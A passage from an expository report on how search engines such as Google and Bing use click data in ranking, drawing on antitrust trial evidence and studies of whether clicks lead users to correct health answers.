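Effort probably explains why some successful searches left people dissatisfied. Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) observe in *Struggling and Success in Web Search* that people who struggle during a search end up frustrated even if they reach their goal. The woman who searched for floating metals was satisfied after five queries and a change of search engine, but others might have rated the same search poorly.

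### When satisfaction follows success

Satisfaction and success are more closely related on some tasks than on others. In Guo's phone study, participants rated both after each task, and the two ratings were highly correlated (0.81). The tasks were practical and fairly easy, such as finding a bus schedule or the way to a shopping centre. However, participants judged their own success, so the correlation shows only that people who think they have succeeded tend to be satisfied.

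The search game provides better evidence, as three-quarters of the submitted answers were correct. Its questions had short, definite answers, and players had to name a page that supported their answer, which gave them a reason to look at the page again. Few people do that in ordinary searching. Liu and colleagues found more disagreement, but they compared success with satisfaction ratings, not with whether people submitted an answer, so the difference in tasks can't by itself explain the gap between the two studies.

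Satisfaction should follow success most closely when users can discover that an answer is wrong before they stop searching, because the log then records their reaction. Someone looking for their bank's login page can see at once that they have reached another company's site. Someone fixing a computer can try the suggested command and, if it fails, go back to the results for another.

One task in the phone study was to find a university swimming pool's hours for that day. Participants rated the search straight after finishing it, so anyone given the wrong hours would not yet have known they were wrong.

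## How search engines used clicks in ranking

A biased signal can still improve a ranking. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (2006), by the Microsoft researchers Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, compared ranking formulas that used data on users' behaviour with formulas that did not. It drew on 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions with a popular search engine. The behaviour data improved the ranking by as much as 31%, measured against human judges' ratings of relevance. The researchers called this a gain in accuracy, by which they meant agreement with those ratings, and the judges did not rate whether the results were true.

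Their result seems to conflict with the later tests on Baidu's logs, in which methods trained on clicks did worse than a traditional text-matching formula. The difference is probably due partly to how the researchers used clicks. Agichtein and colleagues trained a formula to reproduce judges' ratings, using clicks as one kind of evidence among many, so it could learn to discount clicks that disagreed with the ratings. The formulas in the Baidu tests learned to reproduce the clicks themselves, after corrections for bias, with no ratings to check them against.

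Exhibits and testimony from the antitrust case against Google show that it has done some of each. The US government and a group of states brought the case in October 2020. They argued that exclusive contracts had made Google the default search engine on most phones and browsers and so given it far more user data than its rivals could collect. Their argument depended partly on how much clicks improved search, so Google's engineers had to explain under oath how the company used clicks.

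### How Navboost works

Navboost, the "giant table" that the court described, counts the clicks each page gets for each query. Google can separate these counts by users' location and type of device, according to Nayak, Google's vice president of search, in call notes that the US Department of Justice published. Google can also use the table to look up the pages people clicked for a query or the queries that led people to a page.

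Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who spent many years developing Navboost, described the company's basic click signal as dwell time, or how long users stayed on a page before returning to the results. His account appears in *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), another set of call notes that the department published as an exhibit.

Google uses the most recent 13 months of data, but it used 18 months until 2017, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.

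When a new user types the query, Google looks up what earlier users did and adjusts each page's score, with larger adjustments when it has more data. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Lehman described a rare query for which one person had clicked on one result and two people on another. Those earlier users might be in the United States and the current user in Australia, and perhaps none of the earlier users looked far enough down the page to see a better result, so Navboost changes the scores only mildly. For a common query, Google has more confidence in the clicks and can change the scores dramatically.

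Google's formula is not public, but a company could do this with a simple calculation. Suppose users click on a typical result 10% of the times they see it. Before calculating a page's click rate, the company adds 100 imaginary views and 10 imaginary clicks to the page's totals.

| | Rare query | Common query |
|---|---|---|
| Times users saw the page | 3 | 30,000 |
| Clicks | 2 | 20,000 |
| Raw click rate | 67% | 67% |
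| Adjusted click rate | 11.7% (12 ÷ 103) | 66.5% (20,010 ÷ 30,100) |

The page hardly moves for the rare query and moves a long way for the common one, although the raw rates are the same.

Giving clicks more weight for popular queries is sensible if the company wants to know which page users prefer, but it doesn't stop the system from promoting an inaccurate page that most users prefer. If people who ask about yoga and asthma tend to choose a blog that promises a cure, the system will promote that blog most strongly when the query is popular, which is also when the most people will see it. For a rare version of the question, the few clicks will count for little, and the words on each page and the links to it will mostly decide the order.

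The table also stores users' reactions to a page, not the page's contents, so it can become outdated. Lehman warned in *Ranking*, at a meeting of Google's search staff in late 2016, that the approach fails when a page is new, has recently changed or rarely appears in results. A medical page whose author has just corrected a serious error would still have the old version's click record. A page that was right last year but is now wrong would also keep its record.

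The judge, Amit Mehta, asked Lehman how Google copes with changes in the world, such as Taylor Swift's new relationship with a football player. Lehman replied that older systems, which look for the query's words on the page, respond first, and a separate system then uses clicks as soon as they start to arrive. The COVID-19 pandemic was harder because the word "COVID" was new and many of Google's systems lacked its synonyms. In that emergency, at least, Google did not wait for clicks to improve the results. Lehman recalled a crash effort to update the systems so that people would find relevant information.

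### From remembered clicks to predicted ones

A table of past clicks helps only with queries that someone has typed before. Lehman testified that a few queries are very common and a very large number are rare. As a result, the chance that Google has already seen the next query grows slowly, by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of queries it has processed.

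Google's size therefore matters most for unusual queries. An expert witness examined 3.7 million different query phrases from Google and Bing and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years.

Lehman called Navboost a memorisation system because it stores what people did with a particular query and page. He said most of Google's work on clicks over the previous 10 to 15 years had gone into generalisation systems, which look for patterns. If people made a certain kind of click in 300 similar cases, a generalisation system predicts that they will do the same in the 301st. As Google moved to deep learning, these systems could find more complex patterns.

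RankEmbed, one of these systems, turns each query and each page into a list of numbers, so that a query and a page with related meanings get similar lists. Google can compare the lists quickly and retrieve the closest pages, even those that lack some of the query's words. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, Google trained RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT, on a sample of 70 days of search logs and on scores from quality raters. RankEmbed needed a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and produced better results.

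The evidence about rare queries is less consistent. The court cited Nayak's testimony in finding that RankEmbed particularly helped with them, but the notes of his 2025 call describe RankEmbed as very good on common queries and sometimes poor on rare ones. His testimony concerned RankEmbedBERT, which processed language better, so he may have been comparing two versions of the system.

A system that generalises from clicks can apply users' mistakes, as well as their good judgement, to new searches. Suppose that for hundreds of familiar remedies, people click more on captions that promise a clear benefit than on those that mention mixed evidence. A system that learns this pattern will apply it to a remedy that nobody has searched for. The raters' scores in RankEmbed's training data could counteract the pattern, but only if the raters penalised unsupported promises.

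### Predict, boost and patch

Google's engineers knew that popular results were not always good ones. The clearest statement of this is in *Unified Click Prediction*, an undated internal Google presentation that the government filed with an email Lehman sent in June 2016. The presenter noted that Google had relied more and more on clicks over the previous decade, despite worries about "grandfathering" and "discoverability". Those words probably refer to old pages keeping their rankings while new ones go unseen, as one would expect from position bias.

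The presenter then wrote that showing people what they want to click is not the ultimate goal of ranking, and listed what would go wrong if it were:

- Google would promote low-quality clickbait.
- It would promote results that have real appeal but are not relevant.
- It would be too forgiving of "optionalization", which probably means treating some of the user's words as optional.
- It would demote official pages and promote pornography.

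The third item is technical, but the others concern what users choose freely. The fear about official pages especially matters for accuracy, since the official page is often the best source for a tax deadline or a drug warning. Clarke and colleagues had found that the word "official" in a caption attracted clicks, so the problem may have been limited to queries where something more entertaining competed with the official page.

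The presenter still argued that what users want to click is close to what Google wants to show, and that Google could predict clicks extremely well because it had trillions of examples. The presenter recommended that Google predict which results users will click, boost those results, and then patch up problems with page quality, relevance and so on. The speaker's notes describe this approach as "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." The presenter wrote that it was "not a radical idea", since Google had done it for years.

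The prediction was meant to correct for each result's position on the page. Google's teams had built several systems to estimate what users would click if position gave no result an advantage. As the asthma example showed, these estimates can indicate which caption is more attractive but not which page is right.

#### One million ratings and 100 billion clicks

The presentation's main argument for clicks was that they far outnumbered ratings. Google had about 1 million ratings from its quality raters and about 100 billion clicks, or 100,000 clicks for every rating. The presenter thought the ratings were more than enough to tune the ranking formula but gave only a "low-resolution picture" of how people use results. A pattern that appeared in only a few ratings might appear in hundreds of thousands of clicks.

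For example, some people whose query begins with "dr" are looking for a vet. Google's click data showed that pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title ranked too low for these queries. A set of 15,000 rated examples contained only a couple of relevant cases, so an engineer could hardly have learned the rule from them. The click data contained about a million, roughly as many as all of Google's human ratings combined.

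Clicks are strong evidence when the correct result depends on what users have in mind, because users are the best judges of that. A person looking for their dog's vet knows which Dr Smith they mean and can recognise the right caption. Users also show Google what they meant when they mistype a word, get poor results and type it again correctly. The 2024 ruling lists spelling correction among the things that Google improved with user data.

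Users have no such advantage in judging whether yogic breathing cures asthma. If they share a bias toward the wrong answer, even a hundred billion clicks cannot correct it.

#### Who does the patching

The presenter also explained how engineers' work would change if they predicted clicks. Google received about 1 billion new examples of user behaviour every day. An engineer could train a system on past behaviour and test whether it predicted what users did next better than the existing system. The presenter liked this test because it gave a single number, whereas improving overall search quality meant balancing many things that were hard to measure. Most of that balancing would move "downstream", to later stages of the work, and human ratings would help to test the complete system.

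Under this division of labour, an engineer who correctly predicted that users would click on a false page would have done the job perfectly. Any preference for the true page would have to be added later, as a patch. The presenter did not name accuracy among the problems to patch, although "page quality" could include it. *Ranking for Research*, another internal Google presentation, lists 18 aspects of search quality and does not name accuracy either. The closest are page quality and authority, and the others include freshness, language and whether a page works well on a phone.

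Kim's account shows that Google estimated relevance and quality separately. Clicks, links and the words on a page were the three basic ingredients of "topicality", Google's estimate of the page's relevance to a query. A separate score called Q* estimated the page's quality, described in the notes as trustworthiness. Kim called this score "incredibly important" and said people complained about page quality most. He had started the team responsible for it about 17 years earlier, when websites full of cheap articles were crowding the results.

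Q* depends mostly on the website and usually stays the same across queries. It could therefore rank an anonymous blog below a hospital's site whatever users clicked on, but would do less about a false claim on a generally reliable site. Q* may still make some use of user behaviour, because Google has redacted parts of the explanation in the notes. But Google created the team because low-quality sites were ranking too well, so users got better sources because people at the company decided to act, not because clicks alone led it to do so.

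### Reading by proxy

Lehman's 2016 talk included a slide headed "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He said that computers at that time could extract little meaning from a web page, so Google watched how people reacted and memorised their responses. If a page got a positive reaction, Google assumed it was good. He called this account "grossly simplified", but described the method as the source of Google's magic.

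In court almost seven years later, Lehman described the same method as asking people to "read by proxy" for Google. He explained that people react to the previews rather than the whole pages, a weakness the studies of captions had also found. They tend to click on lower-quality results than Google would like to show.

Lehman had also worried about the appearance of the results page, because as it became busier, users did things that the ranking engineers could not interpret. He confirmed that he gave the 2017 talk *Google is magical*, and said he had aimed it at the people who designed the page and decided how many special features to put on it. In the talk, he told them that an extra tap on an information card about alligators had a clear meaning, because the card gave users enough background to know what they were asking for. A card about fleas gave too little background, so a tap on it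 could mean almost anything.

Deep learning later weakened the case for using clicks as a substitute for understanding text. Lehman testified that in 2016 he had expected user data to be essential for teaching machines to understand language. Around 2018, Google's engineers applied a language model called BERT to the short direct answers at the top of the results page, and it beat all their existing systems combined by a large margin. He was surprised that large models could learn language from text alone.

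Google kept using clicks, adding language models to its ranking alongside Navboost. The court found that newer ranking models needed fewer clicks, about 1 billion examples compared with up to 1 trillion for the older systems. Nayak testified that Google kept Navboost partly because deep-learning systems are harder to understand and the company wanted to keep some control over its results.

### How far to trust the engineers

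Many of these statements came from people who had a reason to make clicks sound more or less important. Nayak said in his 2025 call, for example, that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are a poor proxy. Google's lawyers and an expert witness were on the call, and the court had not yet decided whether Google should share its click data with rivals. If clicks were of little use, rivals had lost less by not having them. Lehman had left Google by the time he testified, but Google's lawyer asked him the question about the diminishing value of extra data.

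Some of Google's legal interests conflicted. On a call less than three weeks after Nayak's, with the same expert and outside lawyers, Kim argued that if Google had to hand over its queries and clicks, rivals could easily work out how its ranking fitted together. That would be a good argument against sharing the data only if the data revealed a great deal.

In the internal Google presentation *Ranking for Research*, the presenter told colleagues to discuss the use of clicks only with people who needed to know. The presenter called Google's public position on the subject "debatable" but wrote that employees should not invent their own. The presenter explained that secrecy was needed because people constantly try to manipulate search results. The presentation also warns that Google is often sued and that lawyers may read employees' emails, so even internal documents are not always candid.

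Other employees were trying to persuade their colleagues that clicks mattered. In *Logging & Ranking*, Google's 2020 presentation on turning user behaviour into judgements of quality, the speaker called learning from logs "the main mechanism behind ranking". The speaker also admitted to "selling something", since the talk asked the team that kept the logs to remember the ranking team's needs. Lehman said he had used the word "magic" to inspire the designers whose help he wanted.

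The claim that clicks favour some poor results is credible despite these doubts. *Unified Click Prediction* made it in an internal presentation that recommended using more clicks and that, according to the government's exhibit, dates from years before the lawsuit. The engineers had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own proposal. *Ranking for Research* also called the link between users' behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous" and said that it took a lot of traffic to draw conclusions from a live experiment.

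Nayak's statement is harder to reconcile with the plan to predict clicks and boost the results. The two are consistent if he was emphasizing "simply", because Google also patched the ranking afterwards. The company may also have changed its methods between the presentation and his call. Either way, both sources present clicks as useful but not as sufficient.

### What the court found and ordered

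The court valued clicks more highly than Google's lawyers did, ruling in 2024 that user data is "a critical input that directly improves quality" at every stage of search. The data helps Google decide which sites to visit and how often, which queries its index needs to cover, what a misspelled query means and how to order the results. The court accepted that user data has diminishing returns, but found that nobody had established where they begin. It noted that Google still paid to store enormous amounts of data.

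These findings support the view that usage signals made search more useful, but they don't establish that the signals favoured true pages over false ones. The court said search engines learn from clicks about users' interests, the relevance of results and the quality of pages. Because it was deciding a competition dispute, it did not need to check the pages' claims against outside evidence.

In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of the data with qualified competitors. Google must share the queries and user interactions behind Glue, which include Navboost's, and those it used to train RankEmbed. It must provide each of these at least twice so that competitors get fresh information, but it may keep the ranking models themselves. In December 2025, the court issued a further opinion with its final judgment and required competitors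 to show every year that they still qualify.

Google appealed on 16 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The government and the states also appealed. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, they defended the data sharing and argued that the court had wrongly rejected a ban on Google's payments for preset placement. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

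Google also asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. MLex (2026) reported that he refused in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away, but left Google free to ask again. The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access.

If the order stands, rivals will receive Google's record of what users clicked, but not the scores its quality raters gave to pages. They could use the record to predict which results users will click and rank those higher, but they would need their own way to identify popular pages that do not deserve a higher ranking. Kim thought the record would help them start, because a competitor could infer from it which sites Google treats as authoritative.

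## Whether clicks led people to correct health answers

The court had no reason to check whether the pages Google's users clicked on were correct. Ryen White, a Microsoft researcher, had already checked this for the company's search engine, Bing, in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013). His study is the most direct test of whether people who search for a medical fact end up clicking on a correct answer.

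White took 1,000 medical yes-no questions that people had typed into Bing in September 2012 and had two physicians answer them. The physicians agreed on a yes or a no for 674 questions, and the test covers only these. The answer was yes for 55.2% of them. Other people labelled the answers given in the captions and pages that Bing had returned.

### A preference for "yes"

Users gave 71.6% of their clicks to "yes" captions and 28.4% to "no" captions. If they had always clicked the correct answer, and the questions had been equally popular, about 55% of clicks would have gone to "yes" captions.

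Bing could have caused this imbalance by ranking "yes" pages higher, so White controlled for rank. Users still favoured "yes". White also looked at skips, which Joachims had used as evidence of preference. Users skipped a "no" caption to click a "yes" caption 42% of the time, and did the reverse only 9% of the time. The gap may exaggerate their preference, because Bing's results were strongly skewed towards one answer, usually "yes", whatever the truth was, so a user who skipped a caption was more likely to land on a "yes".

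White next compared the physicians' answers with the top result and the pages people reached through their first and last satisfied clicks (usually visits of at least 30 seconds).

| Where the answer comes from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Bing's top result | 45.0% |
| First satisfied click | 50.0% |
| Last satisfied click | 52.3% |
| Answering "yes" to all 674 questions | 55.2% |

Users' clicks favored correct answers slightly more than Bing's ranking did. If Bing had moved the page with the last satisfied click to the top, its top result would have been right about 7 percentage points more often. Of the study's findings, this one best supports the idea that clicks reward accuracy.

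But the improvement doesn't show that users could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who answered "yes" to every question would have scored 55.2%, and the users had no clear advantage over that. The comparison is rough, because the first three rows cover only a subset of the 674 questions, and that subset may have had a different share of "yes" answers.

The errors were concentrated in questions whose correct answer was no. For these, the top result and the satisfied clicks were right only 22.9% to 29.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy must have been much higher when the answer was yes, because the overall figures were 45% to 52%.

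If Bing had learned its users' preference perfectly and put a "yes" page first for every question, its top result would have been correct about 55% of the time instead of 45%, but wrong every time the true answer was no. An engineer who looked only at the overall score would have seen a large improvement, even though people who asked whether a harmless symptom meant cancer, or whether a useless remedy worked, would have been worse off.

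White also surveyed Microsoft employees about their own past searches. 85% of the employees said they had found an answer, and 92% of those were confident in it. They were not the people in the logs, and employees of a software company may search better than most. But if Bing's users were equally confident in the answers they settled on, at least 40% of those answers were wrong and the user was confident in them (92% confident plus 48% wrong, minus 100%). Users who were confident in a wrong answer would have had no reason to search again, complain or switch to another engine.

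### What people believed before they searched

A click log can't show whether a user chose "yes" because the caption was persuasive or because they already believed the answer was yes. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz (2015) asked people for their beliefs before, during and after a search.

White and Horvitz also used a stricter standard of truth than two doctors' opinions. They took questions from Bing's logs for July to September 2013 and matched them to reviews published by Cochrane, a health research charity, in which panels of experts weigh the existing trials of a treatment. For example, "does melatonin work for jet lag" matched a review with a positive conclusion, and "do antibiotics help with colds" matched one with a negative conclusion. They chose 67 treatments that help, 67 that don't and 67 for which the evidence is inconclusive, so a random guess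 would be right a third of the time.

White and Horvitz paid people online to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that each treatment worked. The participants then looked at Bing's results for as long as they liked and gave a new estimate. The researchers counted an estimate below 30 as "does not help", one above 70 as "helps" and anything between as "inconclusive".

Across 1,890 searches, the participants' first estimates were right 35.6% of the time. Bing's top result was right on 34.1% of the results pages. Participants abandoned a correct belief for an incorrect one about as often as they did the opposite, so searching didn't clearly make them more accurate. It did make them more confident, whatever they believed. The Cochrane summaries would have given them the answer and were free online, but none appeared among the top results.

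The scoring was strict, so some of the pages counted as wrong were probably too cautious rather than contrary to the evidence. On average, people who read the top page for an effective treatment put the chance that it worked at 68%. If White and Horvitz used the same cut-offs for pages as for beliefs, a page with that rating would count as inconclusive and therefore wrong.

The ratings also show that Bing's results contained some information about whether a treatment works. Across the top eight results, pages about effective treatments had an average rating of 67.9, and pages about ineffective ones 57.1. But most people would find a page mildly encouraging if it made a treatment sound 57% likely to work, so they could use this difference only if they knew that such a page was a bad sign.

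Participants' existing beliefs strongly affected which pages they clicked. The next table shows the share of clicks that went to pages supporting the treatment, excluding neutral pages. It also shows how long participants stayed on pages that matched or contradicted those beliefs.

| Belief before searching | Clicks on "helps" pages, Bing's results | Clicks on "helps" pages, balanced results | Time on a page that agreed | Time on a page that disagreed |
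|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not help | 39% | 35% | 43 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Unsure | 61% | 59% | – | – |
| Helps | 75% | 70% | 42 seconds | 28 seconds |

A search engine that used the 30-second rule would tend to credit pages for agreeing with their readers. People who believed in a treatment stayed for an average of 42 seconds on pages that agreed with them and 28 seconds on pages that contradicted them, just too short to count as a satisfied click. These are averages, so some visits to contradictory pages would still have counted. Readers were also inclined to believe in treatments before they searched, with a median estimate of at least 56 even for treatments that Cochrane had found ineffective.

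The column for balanced results comes from a second experiment by White and Horvitz. For each of 40 treatments, half of them effective, they made a results page listing five pages that said it worked and five that said it didn't, in random order. People who were unsure beforehand still gave 59% of their clicks to the pages that said it worked. Over thousands of clicks, a much smaller lean would be enough to put a wrong page ahead. Among all participants, 43% moved toward believing in the treatment and 25% moved away from it.

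Neither rank nor the number of pages on each side can explain the preference in this experiment. Medical knowledge can't easily explain it either, because half of the treatments didn't work. The participants were doing paid tasks rather than worrying about their own health. A real patient might read more carefully, but might also hope more strongly that the treatment works.

### Clicks, wording and the supply of pages

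These experiments establish that users lean toward "yes", but not that this preference made Bing's results lean the same way, because there are at least two other explanations.

One cause of the skew towards treatments is the wording of queries. People usually ask whether a treatment works, not whether it fails, and an engine that matches words will find pages framed the same way. In *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, White and Hassan (2014) traced bias to particular words in queries, as well as to the engine's ranking signals and its index, the collection of pages it can return. White and Horvitz report from that work that the word "help", as in "Does yoga help asthma", brings up more results in favour of a treatment, and that "can" also contributes to the skew.

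In the patent application *Compensating for Bias in Search Results*, Microsoft researchers Horvitz, Awadallah and White (2016) propose ways to correct the problem. They observe that pages using a professional word such as "treat" tend to be more accurate than pages using a colloquial one such as "help", which a worried parent is more likely to type. They also note that users tend to favour captions that mention alarming conditions, such as a heart attack or stroke. Clicks can therefore lead people to frightening answers as well as reassuring ones, since a "yes" is bad news when the question is whether a headache means a tumour.

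*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, found that the share of results with possible misinformation varied greatly with a query's wording. When queries about noticing a symptom used the vocabulary of alternative medicine, 54.1% of the relevant results contained possible misinformation, compared with 6.3% to 7.1% for queries with clinical vocabulary. Even the carefully worded query "evidence-based breast cancer recovery" returned possible misinformation in 15 of 55 relevant results. However, TikTok is a video app, and its search works differently from a web search engine's.

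The effect of a query's wording is hard to separate completely from the effect of clicks. In a system such as Navboost, clicks by people who type "help" influence the results shown to the next person who types it. If believers in a remedy tend to use one phrase and sceptics another, each group's clicks may produce a ranking that suits its own beliefs.

The other explanation is the supply of pages. People who sell a remedy, or feel better after taking it, have more reason to write about it than people who tried it and noticed nothing. White and Hassan found that Bing's index contained more pages in favour of treatments than against them. An engine that chose relevant pages at random would therefore still return more favourable pages than unfavourable ones.

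The bias in favor of treatments also appears in scientific papers. Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search*, collected papers on treatments from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search engine for medical research. They found that simply following the opinions in those papers led to overestimates of how well treatments worked. This suggests that part of the bias exists before a web search engine ranks anything, though PubMed's own ranking may have contributed.

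White and Hassan found that clicks contributed to the bias in Bing's results. According to White and Horvitz's summary, the causes included Bing's use of aggregated searcher behaviour, the query words and the index. *Content Bias in Online Health Search* concludes that Bing's results amplified biases that searchers already had. White's follow-up study, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, likewise warns that a ranking that learns from searchers' choices can become skewed when many searchers share the same prior beliefs.

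The best evidence would come from ranking the same pages for the same questions twice, once with click data and once without, and counting how often the top result was correct each time. White's logs from 2012 can't provide this comparison, because earlier clicks had already helped produce the ranking users saw. We can therefore reasonably say that clicks reinforced a bias toward "yes", but not that they created it or how much of it they caused.

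Even without that figure, the evidence suggests that clicks did not reward accuracy, because White's users mostly clicked on pages that overpromised. If clicks had rewarded accuracy, users would have skipped those pages and the engine would have learned to rank them lower. That would have countered the positive wording of queries and the oversupply of optimistic pages.

*Belief Dynamics in Web Search* also found that search engines could shift some people's beliefs by changing the order and availability of answers, although strongly held beliefs were difficult to change and contrary information could backfire. It concluded that engines could help people reach correct answers more often if they took factual correctness into account. The patent application suggests, for example, showing two rankings together, one that gives more weight to popularity and one that gives more weight to truth.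 The application shows that researchers at a search company recognized that popularity and truth could produce different rankings, though it isn't evidence that Bing ever adopted the idea.

### Health searches since then

By 2021, people could do better than chance on similar questions. Hashavit and colleagues gave 117 people short stories in which a friend was considering a treatment and wanted to know whether it worked. Participants could use any search engine and write their own queries. Their bonus rose by 20 cents for each correct answer and fell by 20 cents for each wrong one. Most of the 40 questions came from White and Hassan's collection, and three physicians determined the correct answers from Cochrane reviews.

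Participants answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. They overestimated the treatment in 34% of their answers and underestimated it in 19%. A bachelor's degree made no significant difference. Participants may have done better than White and Horvitz's because their search results were better, but the bonus also gave them a reason to be careful, and the two groups did different tasks.

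Cochrane's summaries were missing from the top results in the earlier study, but in 2021, 12% of the answers came from Cochrane's website and another 31% from PubMed. The PubMed answers, however, were the least accurate of those from the most popular sites, and the most likely to overestimate a treatment.

People could evidently reach a reliable site and still get the answer wrong. One question was whether melatonin treats dementia, and the correct answer was no. A participant who got it wrong had found a passage on the Mayo Clinic's website saying that melatonin might improve sleep and reduce evening confusion in people with dementia. The passage is about symptoms, but a reader could easily take it as a yes, and a search engine can't prevent that by favouring trustworthy sites.

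These searches would also have looked successful to a company that measured effort from its logs, although more than half of the answers were wrong. Participants used only one query for 87% of the questions and opened no more than two links for 75%.

In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) submitted 150 yes-no questions from TREC's health misinformation track to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and collected the top 20 results for each. They used an AI model to classify the most relevant passages as answering yes, no or neither. The researchers acknowledge that this method makes some mistakes, but it let them check thousands of pages.

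Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the correct answer. Most of the rest gave no clear answer. Among pages that answered the question, 80% to 90% were right, and the researchers put the share of wrong answers at 10% to 15%. They found no significant difference between any two of the engines.

This looks much better than the 45.0% that White found for Bing's top result in 2012. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the two figures are not directly comparable. TREC's organisers chose their questions, whereas White used queries that people had typed. A third of TREC's questions were about COVID-19, for which at least Google had made an emergency effort to improve its results. The engines had also changed in many other ways, so the better results are not evidence that clicks had made them more accurate on health questions.

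Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found no significant fall in correctness from the first search result to the twentieth, and took this as a sign that the engines were good at finding answers. It also means that the engines did not rank correct pages noticeably above incorrect ones. If users' clicks had pushed correct pages up the rankings, the first few results should have been more accurate than later ones. The pattern would make sense if the engines mostly kept out unreliable sites and then ordered the remaining pages by relevance.

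The TikTok audit found a worse pattern when symptom searches used the language of alternative medicine. Possible misinformation made up 63.8% of the relevant results in the first five positions and 48.9% in positions 11 to 25. The audit didn't test why, so it can't show whether users' behaviour put those videos at the top.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also simulated two kinds of user. The "lazy" user accepted the first clear answer on the list, and the "diligent" user collected three answers and went with the majority. The diligent user inspected between four and six results on average, compared with two or fewer for the lazy user, but made decisions that were no better and sometimes worse. This suggests that measures of effort need not penalise accurate searches, since at least on these questions, an engine could have rewarded short searches without favouring wrong answers.

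Neither simulated user had any beliefs, though. Both read down the list and used the answers they found, whereas White's users skipped results that said "no" to reach ones that said "yes". The simulation is therefore better evidence of which answers search engines offer than of which answers people take from them.

The engines also did much worse than their average on a few questions. The researchers picked out those that every AI model in the study had answered wrongly, such as whether evening primrose oil treats eczema. In two of the three years of TREC questions, only 4% to 6% of the top ten results for these hard questions gave the correct answer, compared with 53% to 60% for all questions. In the other year, the figures were 23% and 50%. There were only a handful of hard questions, so the exact figures mean little, but they fit the idea that errors cluster where a misconception is widespread.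 Clicks would help least on such questions, because the people clicking would share the misconception.

Ranked links now seldom appear alone on such searches. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers ran Google searches from the United States using health questions designed to test AI systems. Google returned an AI Overview for 3,481 of the 3,610 captured searches (96%). Many of the questions were longer than an ordinary query, so the share may be lower in everyday use. When an overview does appear, users may read its answer before looking at any caption, and they may click a link below it only to confirm what they just read.

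## Health misinformation and ranking by correctness

Search logs are a poor way to test whether users treat true and false pages differently, because the search engine has already chosen which pages people see. Several other research groups have therefore built their own results pages, as White and Horvitz did, so they know which results are false and how many there are.

### Results pages with known errors

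Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 students to decide whether each of ten medical treatments helps, doesn't help, or has inconclusive evidence behind it. According to Cochrane reviews, five of the treatments help and five don't.

Each student judged two treatments without search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. The first correct result ranked either first or third. Such a lopsided mix is realistic, since White and Hassan had found that about 81% of Bing's top ten results for treatment queries said the treatment helped.

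Abualsaud and Smucker later analysed the students' clicks in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (2019). The table combines the two papers. A decision counts as harmful only if it is the opposite of the truth, so "inconclusive" is wrong but not harmful.

| Results page | Clicks on correct pages | Clicks on incorrect pages | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
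|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, first result correct | 2.72 | 0.62 | 70% | 6% |
| Mostly correct, first two incorrect | 2.45 | 1.07 | 59% | 13% |
| No results | – | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly incorrect, first result correct | 1.03 | 2.42 | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly incorrect, first two incorrect | 0.88 | 2.76 | 23% | 41% |

Students did much worse with mostly incorrect results than with no results, even though the top three always included a correct page. Half of the students who saw no results correctly said that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes, but none of those who saw mostly incorrect results did. Among students who saw mostly incorrect results, those who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest.

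The clicks show little sign that students could tell correct pages from incorrect ones. Students saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect results. Per question, they clicked on an average of 1.77 correct and 1.71 incorrect pages, and spent 54.5 seconds in total on each kind. They therefore spent about 31 seconds per click on correct pages and 32 on incorrect ones, so the average visit to either would just pass the 30-second rule. The design may have hidden a slight preference for correct pages, because incorrect pages were in second place more often. But a search engine trained on these clicks would have learned very little about which pages were correct.

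Students' decisions tended to agree with the last page they opened. When most results were incorrect, students whose last click was on a correct page made the right decision 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those who ended on an incorrect page. The first click made a smaller difference (29% if the page was correct and 21% if it was incorrect). Abualsaud and Smucker suggest that people give more weight to what they read last, but note that students may instead have stopped when they found a page that confirmed what they already believed. In either case, an engine that counts the last click as a success would often reward the page that the user believed.

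### Likes and dislikes

In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014) asked 197 online workers to spend ten minutes learning about vaccination with what looked like ordinary Google. Every result had a like and a dislike button beside it, which gave the workers a more direct way to respond to a result than clicking on it.

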